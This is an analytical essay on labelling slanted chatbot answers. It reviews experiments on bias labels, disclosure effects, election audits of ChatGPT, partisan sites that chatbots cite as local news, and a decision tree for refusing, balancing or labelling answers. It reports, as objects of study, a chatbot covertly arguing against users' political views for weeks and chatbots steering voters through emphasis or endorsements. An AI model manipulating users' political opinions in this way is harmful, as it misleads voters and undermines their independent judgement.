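None of these experiments put a numerical score beside a chatbot's answer. A useful test would give the same slanted answer to three groups, one with no label, one with "This answer favours raising the minimum wage" and one with "Slant: +67". Another group would read a balanced answer. If the sentence and the number had the same effect on readers' views, developers could use the sentence and avoid choosing which position scores zero. If the number brought readers' views closer to the balanced group's than the sentence did,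 developers would also need to test deliberately wrong numbers, to find out whether readers were weighing the answer or just following the score.

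## How labels can mislead

Readers who follow a label without weighing the answer can end up worse informed, even if the label is accurate. Some of the evidence concerns AI answers, but the rest comes from news headlines, pictures and human advisers, and may not apply to chatbots.

### Rejecting accurate content

Most experiments on labels measure how much a label reduces persuasion, but a reduction helps only if readers would otherwise believe something false. In an invented example, a chatbot's answer in favour of a higher minimum wage makes one true claim and one false one. One group of 100 people reads the answer without a label, and another 100 read it with the label "This answer favours raising the minimum wage."

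| Claim | Believe it without the label | Believe it with the label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: better-paid workers stay longer in their jobs | 70 | 55 | 15 more people are wrong |
| False: no increase has ever cost anybody a job | 40 | 25 | 15 fewer people are wrong |

The label made readers more doubtful but no better at telling true claims from false ones, since 130 of their 200 judgements were correct with or without it. Both rows would look equally successful in an experiment that measured only persuasion. If the chatbot made nine true claims for every false one, the label would reduce the share of correct judgements from 69% to 57%.

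A bias label may lead readers to doubt the facts in an answer, even when those facts are true. The sensible response to a slanted answer is to ask what it leaves out.

Warnings have already led people to reject accurate AI answers. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, a chatbot argued for views that most economists accept. A strong warning reduced persuasion by 28%, so more people kept a false belief.

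The evidence on labels that name an AI as the author is mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people consider text less accurate when a label attributes it to an AI. It warns that such labels could lower trust in accurate AI text and raise trust in inaccurate, unlabeled text. Gallegos and colleagues found no such drop in perceived accuracy for their policy messages.

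Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union true and false news posts and asked them to judge which were true. Some posts had AI-generated pictures and others had human-made ones. A control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw pictures marked "AI-Generated", and in one of these groups some labels were wrong or missing.

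The labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims that came with AI pictures. People judged 84.9% of these claims correctly when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But the groups with labels were also less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures. Overall, they were slightly worse than the control group at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.47 on a measure where zero means guessing. That difference was barely significant, so the safer conclusion is that the labels didn't improve people's overall ability to tell true claims from false ones.

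These labels described only how the picture was made, but participants seem to have treated them as judgments about whether the claim was true. Readers of a bias label could similarly mistake a slanted answer for a false one.

### Taking unlabelled answers as neutral

If a developer labels only the answers it considers slanted, readers may assume that the rest are balanced. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found a similar problem with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020).

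In the first experiment of "The Implied Truth Effect" (Pennycook et al., 2020), 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

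These effects are tiny, perhaps because the warning was easy to miss. In the second experiment, the warning was the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, and 1,568 people who share political content online said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, and another saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third group saw the "FALSE" stamps and also "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines.

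| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, with a stamp | | | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share the false headlines without one. Stamps therefore do more good than harm only if enough false headlines get them. A stamp reduced sharing by 13.7 percentage points and a missing stamp increased it by 6.4, so the two effects would balance if about 32% of false headlines had stamps. Pennycook and colleagues also put the threshold at about a third, but the ratings in their first experiment imply a threshold of about a fifth.

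It can be perfectly rational to trust an unlabelled item more. Let b be the share of a chatbot's answers that are balanced, and c the share of its slanted answers that get a label. If balanced answers never get a label, the chance that an unlabelled answer is balanced is

b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

Suppose half of an AI's answers are balanced and half are slanted. A reader who believes that the developer labels 80% of the slanted answers should be 83% sure that an unlabelled answer is balanced. If the developer labels only 20% of them, the correct figure is 56%. The reader reasons correctly but overestimates the share of slanted answers that the developer labels.

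Pennycook and colleagues built a fuller model of this kind, which also allows for mistakes by fact-checkers, and their survey results fit it. When only false headlines had stamps, 38.3% of people thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped ones. This fell to 16.0% when true headlines could have stamps too.

The experiment with pictures partly supports the effect. People in the groups with labels were more likely than the control group to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, most of which had no label. They were no more likely to believe true claims with human-made pictures, which the effect should also have made more credible.

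None of these experiments tested unlabelled answers from a chatbot. The effect could be weaker with a chatbot, because readers see headlines without a stamp alongside stamped ones in a feed, but usually read a chatbot's answers one at a time. Someone who had never seen the chatbot label an answer would have no reason to notice that a label was missing.

A developer could also leave labels off on purpose. Jin, Luca and Martin studied a simple game in which one player decides whether to disclose information to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld what was less favourable, and recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. If labels were voluntary, a developer might advertise its balanced answers and leave the others unlabelled, and readers might not suspect that the unlabelled answers were less balanced.

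### Disclosing a bias and becoming more biased

Disclosure may also change the behaviour of the person who makes it. Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005. In it, 147 students played a guessing game with six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator.

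One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other two had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of these two, a notice in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed how the adviser earned money.

| Average per jar | No conflict of interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
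| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

With disclosure, advisers exaggerated more than twice as much. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions had risen by $4.00, so the estimators' errors grew.

Cain and his colleagues give two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. They may also feel less guilty about misleading people who have read a warning, an effect the researchers call moral licensing.

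The jars were a poor test of whether readers lose out, because nearly everybody underestimated how much money was in them. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right. Errors were still larger under disclosure because individual guesses varied more. Cain admits that discounting inflated advice could move estimators away from the truth.

He and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of local houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $255,394 when they disclosed the conflict and $236,137 when they didn't. The evidence that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

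Other researchers have found that disclosure can make advice less biased. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments in which this happened because advisers had a reputation to protect, could be punished for bad advice, or worked under a norm of putting clients first. They object that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas real advisers are often biased without meaning to be and can plausibly deny it. Cain is defending his own results, but the objection is reasonable.

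Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that disclosure reminds advisers of whatever norm they think applies, making them less biased if that norm is "clients first" and more biased if it is self-interest. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar study, concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

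### Would an AI developer behave like the advisers?

All of this evidence concerns people advising people. For the same thing to happen with a chatbot, several conditions would have to hold.

Only someone who gains from moving readers' opinions would have a reason to exaggerate. A campaign that runs a chatbot gains from this, but a developer whose model became slanted by accident may not care which way readers' opinions move.

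Anyone who wanted to offset a label's effect would also have to be able to make the answers more slanted. An adviser in the coin experiment only had to write down a bigger number. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure halved their chatbot's influence, so a campaign would need a chatbot twice as persuasive to make up for it. That would be hard if the chatbot was already arguing as well as it could. Nobody has tested whether a model writes more one-sidedly when its instructions include the fact that readers will see a label.

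Moral licensing seems the greater danger. Once every answer carries a warning, the people who train a model might work less to reduce its slant. Cain and Banker think this kind of overreliance may be the most serious side effect of disclosure.

Finally, readers would have to correct too little for bias, and the penalties for bias would have to be weak. Readers often do correct too little, as the search engine experiment showed. The strength of the penalties depends on whether customers would leave a developer over its slant and whether a government would stop buying from it.

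Carnegie Mellon University notes that nearly all the early experiments tested conflicts of interest that advisers couldn't avoid. But a developer can often reduce a slant, and might do so to escape an embarrassing label. It might also look for a way to keep the slant and avoid the label, since Cain found that people will go to some expense to escape the technical conditions that require disclosure.

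Cain and Banker describe patients and clients who follow advice they distrust because rejecting it would look like an insult to the adviser. AI labels probably don't have this side effect, because people can ignore a chatbot's advice unobserved, which eases the pressure. Readers may also take a disclosure as a sign of honesty, but the evidence that this happens with AI disclaimers is weak.

### Choosing the chatbot that agrees

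People who can see a source's slant may use that information to find sources that agree with them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1, one leaning left and one leaning right. Each searched only fact-checking sites and news outlets from its own side, and was instructed to reflect that side's principles.

The researchers listed outlets that each chatbot used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning one and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. During the conversation, blue or red badges also showed each source's political leaning. The researchers didn't tell participants that the chatbots themselves leaned left or right, but most people recognised the slant from these clues and the answers.

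In one of the two experiments, 293 Americans chose which chatbot to use.

| Participants | Chose the left-leaning chatbot | Chose the right-leaning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

Most partisans chose the chatbot on their own side, but more than a third of conservatives didn't. The experiment can't show how an explicit label would have changed these choices, because nobody saw one. It also had no neutral chatbot, so some people may have picked the one they considered less biased.

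Choosing a chatbot that leaned their way did readers limited harm in this case, because both chatbots were usually right. The left-leaning one judged 88% to 91% of true headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. Both had instructions to cite independent fact-checkers where possible. When a chatbot correctly called a headline false, people who had chosen their chatbot trusted that headline 0.85 points less on a five-point scale. Trust fell less when the false headline suited the reader's politics.

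The other experiment gave all 412 participants both chatbots in turn, and verdicts from the opposing side's chatbot worked nearly as well as those from their own side's. The main exception was that true headlines that went against the reader's politics gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. People who avoid the other side's chatbot may therefore miss corrections that could have worked.

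Fact-checking can't settle a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage, so it wouldn't keep two opposing chatbots from giving very different answers. If each argued its own side under a label that accurately stated which way it leaned, readers could choose the one they already agreed with and never see the other side's arguments.

### Labelling every answer

Defenders of labels can reply that developers could avoid the problem of unlabelled answers by labelling every answer, including balanced ones. Pennycook and colleagues' experiment with "TRUE" stamps supports this. When some true headlines were stamped as well, people were no more willing than the control group to share unstamped false headlines. They were less willing to share unstamped true headlines, but that wouldn't matter if every item had a label. Fact-checkers can't check every news story, but a developer can label every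 answer automatically.

A label that calls an answer balanced is a promise of neutrality, which supporters of labelling wanted to avoid making. If the label is wrong, it could also make a slanted answer more misleading than it would be without the label. In He and colleagues' experiments, people often followed a chatbot's mistaken verdicts. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, roughly as much as a correct verdict raised it.

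A developer could make clear what a missing slant warning means by labelling some answers "We checked this answer and found no clear slant" and others "We haven't checked this answer". Readers might still reject accurate content because it was labelled as leaning one way, though, and labels on every answer would make it even easier for them to pick the ones they agree with.

### Labels from outsiders

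Independent organisations could set the labels instead, so developers wouldn't be tempted to stay silent about their own slant. Warnings seem to work even on readers who have little trust in the people who issue them. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. MIT Sloan reports that warnings reduced belief in false headlines even among the quarter of participants who trusted fact-checkers least.

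It is less clear that outsiders' labels work better than other labels. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed. In one experiment it cites, by Yaqub and colleagues, fact-checkers' labels deterred people from sharing false news more than labels from news media, the public or an AI did.

These experiments are about false news, where a fact-checker can point to evidence that a fabricated story is false. An organisation that labels an AI answer as slanted must first decide what a balanced answer looks like, and readers who disagree with that decision have better grounds for ignoring the label. Outside organisations also couldn't read each answer before the user does.

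Auditing the developer's labels is more realistic. An auditor could have people from different political sides judge a random sample of answers, then publish how many slanted answers the developer had failed to label and how many balanced ones it had labelled by mistake. Those figures would give readers a better idea of how much to trust an answer without a label. The audit would do less about moral licensing unless it also tracked whether the answers were becoming more slanted.

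## What remains of the harm in elections and other sensitive settings

An accurate label leaves some of a slanted answer's influence. The most effective chatbot notices removed about half, and Fisher and colleagues warn that biased content can still pose risks when labelled, "especially in sensitive contexts".

A setting can be sensitive for several reasons. The reader may have no settled view, so a single answer has a large influence. The decision may be hard to reverse. Many people may receive the same slant, so small effects add up instead of cancelling out. The reader may also be vulnerable, for example because they are ill, frightened or unable to judge the answer.

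During an election, a few chatbots often answer millions of people, including undecided voters who can't take back their votes once they cast them. Legal advice reaches people one at a time, but it can do permanent damage. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) describes immigrants who relied on unverified advice from people who weren't lawyers. Some missed deadlines for legal residency, and the authorities deported others.

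### Half the influence on a million voters

In an invented example, 5 million undecided voters use the same chatbot, and a fifth of them ask it about a close race between candidates A and B. With balanced answers, these 1 million people would split evenly. The chatbot's slanted answers lead 54% of them to vote for A, which gives A a lead of 80,000 votes. A label that removes half the influence brings A's share down to 52%, and A still leads by 40,000. In general:

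added lead = 2 × people who ask × shift in A's share × (1 − share removed)

The shift counts twice because every vote A gains is one that B loses. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | A's added lead with the label |
|---|---|
| None | 40,000 |
| Only half the voters notice the label | 60,000 |
| All 5 million undecided users ask about the race | 200,000 |
| Without a label, the answers would shift A's share by 1 point instead of 4 | 10,000 |
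| Half the voters use an equally slanted chatbot that favours B | 0 |

The example also assumes that everybody votes and that both the slant and the label still have their full effect on election day.

In an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chat of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary answers probably have a smaller effect, because that chatbot was trying to persuade people. A four-point move on the scale also doesn't mean that four in 100 people change their vote.

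The number of people who ask AI about elections is just as uncertain. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded.

The last row of the table shows why a shared slant matters. Opposite slants can cancel out across an electorate, even though each one misleads its readers. A label makes each reader's shift smaller, but if millions of people use the same slanted chatbot, the remaining shifts all go in the same direction.

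### What ChatGPT told voters before the midterms

The Center, part of Princeton University, audited ChatGPT just before the 2026 US midterm elections. Between 31 October and 3 November, it recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to send questions about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

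The researchers tested whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations changed its answers. They sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The researchers did not tell these models whether memory had been on or off.

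ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, so answers with memory on and off would differ somewhat even if memory had no effect. The researchers therefore used the difference between two answers with memory off as a baseline. Turning memory on increased the difference by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. On average, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The Center describes these results as preliminary.

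This effect is small, and a label on a single answer couldn't show it reliably, because AI judges' scores for the same answer often differ by much more than 0.1 points. The audit could detect it only by averaging many answers. The effect probably wouldn't swing an election, because Democrats and Republicans received answers slanted in opposite directions. The greater risk is that people hear a little more of what they already believe. They are unlikely to discount a slant that suits them, so turning memory off may help more than a label would.

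Turning memory off won't make the answers completely impersonal. The Center notes that models often still have access to a user's full name and general location. The audit may therefore understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users. It also measures only the effect of memory, not ChatGPT's overall lean.

The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 ChatGPT answers to requests for voting advice. In Convovo's test, where the researchers had ordered models to choose, GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always named the Democrat. The partisan differences in the Princeton audit seem to have come from what the answers emphasised, which is much harder for a reader to notice than an endorsement.

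The audit covered only ChatGPT. McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

### Partisan websites posing as local news

An answer can also pick up a slant from the web pages a chatbot finds. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers. Its analysts published the results in *Politico* in September 2026. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their description of voters receiving "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

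According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), chatbots cited at least one partisan news site in 48.2% of the 168 answers, and identified a cited site as partisan in only one. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source the chatbot named in the text was a partisan site.

ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. These percentages are consistent with about 24 answers per chatbot, so the ranking is rough. The overall figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary election questions, because NewsGuard chose its questions with these sites in mind.

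Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. If that explains the gap, a chatbot with no political bias of its own could still give slanted answers because one side had published more pages for it to find.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that shows its ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. When it announced the extension, NewsGuard complained that chatbots often present unreliable publishers next to credible ones, with no way for users to tell them apart.

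Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported a similar problem in an NPR test, where ChatGPT drew on sites of unknown origin while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), 19 ChatGPT responses, about half of those tested, cited the network of sites. When NPR asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

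The problem affects more than one party. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes results from a *Washington Post* test of the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence what chatbots tell voters. In the test, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

A label could help here and would be easier to write than a bias score. A developer could write "Every article on this site is about one candidate" without defining a neutral answer, and anybody could check it. Naming the owner would be harder, since NPR couldn't find out who ran the network. But a developer that knows enough to label such a site can also stop its chatbot from relying on it.

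NewsGuard measured what chatbots cited, not whether voters believed the answers or changed their votes, so the harm from these sites could be large or negligible.

### Obvious persuasion still persuades

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla ran the experiment described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their results give reason to doubt the common assumption that hidden persuasion is the dangerous kind and that people can resist persuasion they recognise.

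The researchers had 3,160 registered voters use a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, then assigned them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of them each had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

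The researchers expressed the results as votes by treating a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month as a ballot measure. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

The open chatbot was the one that changed people's minds, even though they could tell what it was doing. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher for bias, than a control group rated a chat about autumn. For the covert chatbot, the differences were only 0.13 and 0.12.

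The two groups heard very different amounts of persuasion, so this doesn't mean that openness makes persuasion stronger. About 40% of the covert group never encountered basic income. When the covert chatbot did bring it up, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open chatbot's effect immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have read their last argument weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for a covert conversation about basic income within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall covert effect but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

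The experiment also had no label. People worked out for themselves that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and an explicit notice might have helped them more. If a notice had halved the influence, as the intent disclosure did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, the open conversation would still have moved the vote by about 10 points, roughly ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion.

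Openness therefore helps mainly by giving regulators and journalists evidence to look for. Velez and colleagues point out that even covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could detect it by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes.

The main protection for now may be that few people discuss elections with AI. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. On their own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms. Both figures count conversations, so the share of people who asked at least once must be higher.

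### Does a label's effect last?

A voter may read a slanted answer weeks before an election, so a label has to protect them for as long as the answer influences them. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a label's protection lasts that long. Orchinik and Rand, for example, measured opinions immediately after a single conversation.

The influence can last for weeks. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. Afterwards, people who had used the slanted chatbot were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those who had used the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

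Readers might remember an argument long after they have forgotten the label beside it. Labels would then remove a smaller share of the harm over time, and results measured immediately would overstate their benefit. The opposite could also happen if a label prompts people to think of counterarguments that they then remember.

Repetition is a separate problem, and the closest evidence on it comes from *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. An AI model, by default from a different company than the chatbot's, checked each answer for 14 kinds of problem, such as flattery and overconfidence. If it found one, a small notice appeared under the answer, and users could click it for an explanation. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of AI's possible harms, but the researchers found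 no clear change in their behaviour.

Political slant wasn't one of the 14 problems, and the study didn't measure opinions, so it can't show whether a bias label's effect would wear off. Elangovan and colleagues made their notices specific because research on privacy and security warnings has found that people start to ignore repeated or vague ones. If people treat bias labels the same way, a fixed disclaimer would lose its effect sooner than a label that changes with the answer.

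Researchers could use Velez and colleagues' platform to properly test whether the effect of a directional label changes over time. They could show the label to some users for eight weeks and compare its effect in the first and last weeks.

### Health and legal advice

No published experiment appears to have tested a directional label, an intent disclosure or a bias score on health or legal advice. Studies of health advice have tested warnings about errors instead, including in the trial where ChatGPT's standard notice made no clear difference to medical students' diagnoses.

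Zhou and colleagues' experiment with warning cards shows which readers a warning affects. Among people who saw only the standard footer, trust in language models was highest among those who understood them least. The cards lowered trust more among people with little knowledge of AI, which narrowed the gap. But these readers became no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and people who don't enjoy analytical thinking were less confident with the cards than with the footer. A warning could therefore leave some patients more worried but no better able to decide when to rely on a chatbot.

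The cards also mattered less for emotional needs. Participants preferred a chatbot to a web search for companionship whether or not they had seen the cards. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people warned about a flattering chatbot still felt understood by it. Lonely or distressed users may be among the people warnings help least.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* reports that nobody knows how often chatbots give legal advice, and that there is no empirical evidence on the quality of that advice. Without that evidence, a developer can hardly label the direction of any bias in it.

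Labels may also be of limited use in these settings because they don't supply the arguments an answer leaves out. Suppose a patient asks whether to have back surgery and the chatbot makes only the case for it. The label "This answer favours surgery" gives the patient a reason for caution, but they don't learn from it what physiotherapy might achieve. Unlike a voter, who can get the other side from a rival campaign, the patient may not know that an alternative exists. And if the evidence does favour surgery, the label could put the patient off a treatment they need.

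### Choosing between refusal, balance and a label

If labels leave this much harm, developers need a rule for when to use them. Fisher and colleagues offer one example, a decision tree of six questions about the user's request.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the user want an opinion rather than information? | Go to 2 | Go to 5 |
| 2. Does the request force a particular viewpoint? | Labelled answer | Go to 3 |
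| 3. Do people commonly debate several views on it? | Go to 4 | Direct answer |
| 4. Is a balanced overview feasible? | Balanced answer | Partial information or avoidance |
| 5. Does it concern disputed facts? | Go to 6 | Direct answer |
| 6. Is the user asking in good faith? | Go to 4 | Refusal |

Fisher and colleagues also recommend refusing clearly harmful requests, although the tree has no separate branch for them.

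A Texan who cares most about the cost of living might ask a chatbot whom to vote for in the Senate race, as in the Princeton audit. The user wants an opinion, but it isn't clear whether the request forces a viewpoint. Fisher and colleagues give "Argue either for or against gun control" as a request that does, because the system has to choose a side. If asking for a candidate counts too, the chatbot should name one and label the answer as biased. If it doesn't, the chatbot would probably give a balanced comparison of the candidates' plans. A developer could also decide that the question is too broad to balance, as Fisher and colleagues do with "Who is the best president?", and have the chatbot avoid it.

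The balanced comparison is the best of these results. A Senate race has few serious candidates, so an answer can cover them all, and an undecided voter needs the other side's case more than a notice that it is missing. A labelled recommendation would also repeat the problem from the invented example, where the influence that remained despite the label still gave one candidate a lead of 40,000 votes.

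Small changes in a question's wording can change how a chatbot handles it. NPR's question about which candidates care about affordability looks like a request for information. A developer who didn't consider the facts disputed would have the chatbot answer directly, without balancing views or adding a bias label. A site devoted to one candidate could then shape the answer without any warning to the reader.

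The tree works better for a request such as "Write an essay arguing for a higher minimum wage". The user wants an opinion piece and has chosen the side, so the tree leads to a labelled answer, which suits a student preparing for a debate.

But a campaign that wanted to mail the same essay to a million undecided voters would get the same result. None of the six questions covers who will read the answer or how much damage a slant could do. The tree also starts from the user's request, so it doesn't cover a campaign that instructs its own chatbot to favour one candidate. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed tree like this is rigid and that its design can be biased.

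Before allowing a labelled answer, developers could add a check for whether its slant could affect a vote, a medical treatment or a legal right. If it could, the chatbot would give a balanced answer whenever feasible, even if the user asked it to pick a side. This would settle the Texas question, but it would be harder to apply to the essay because the chatbot usually can't tell whether the user is a student or a campaign.
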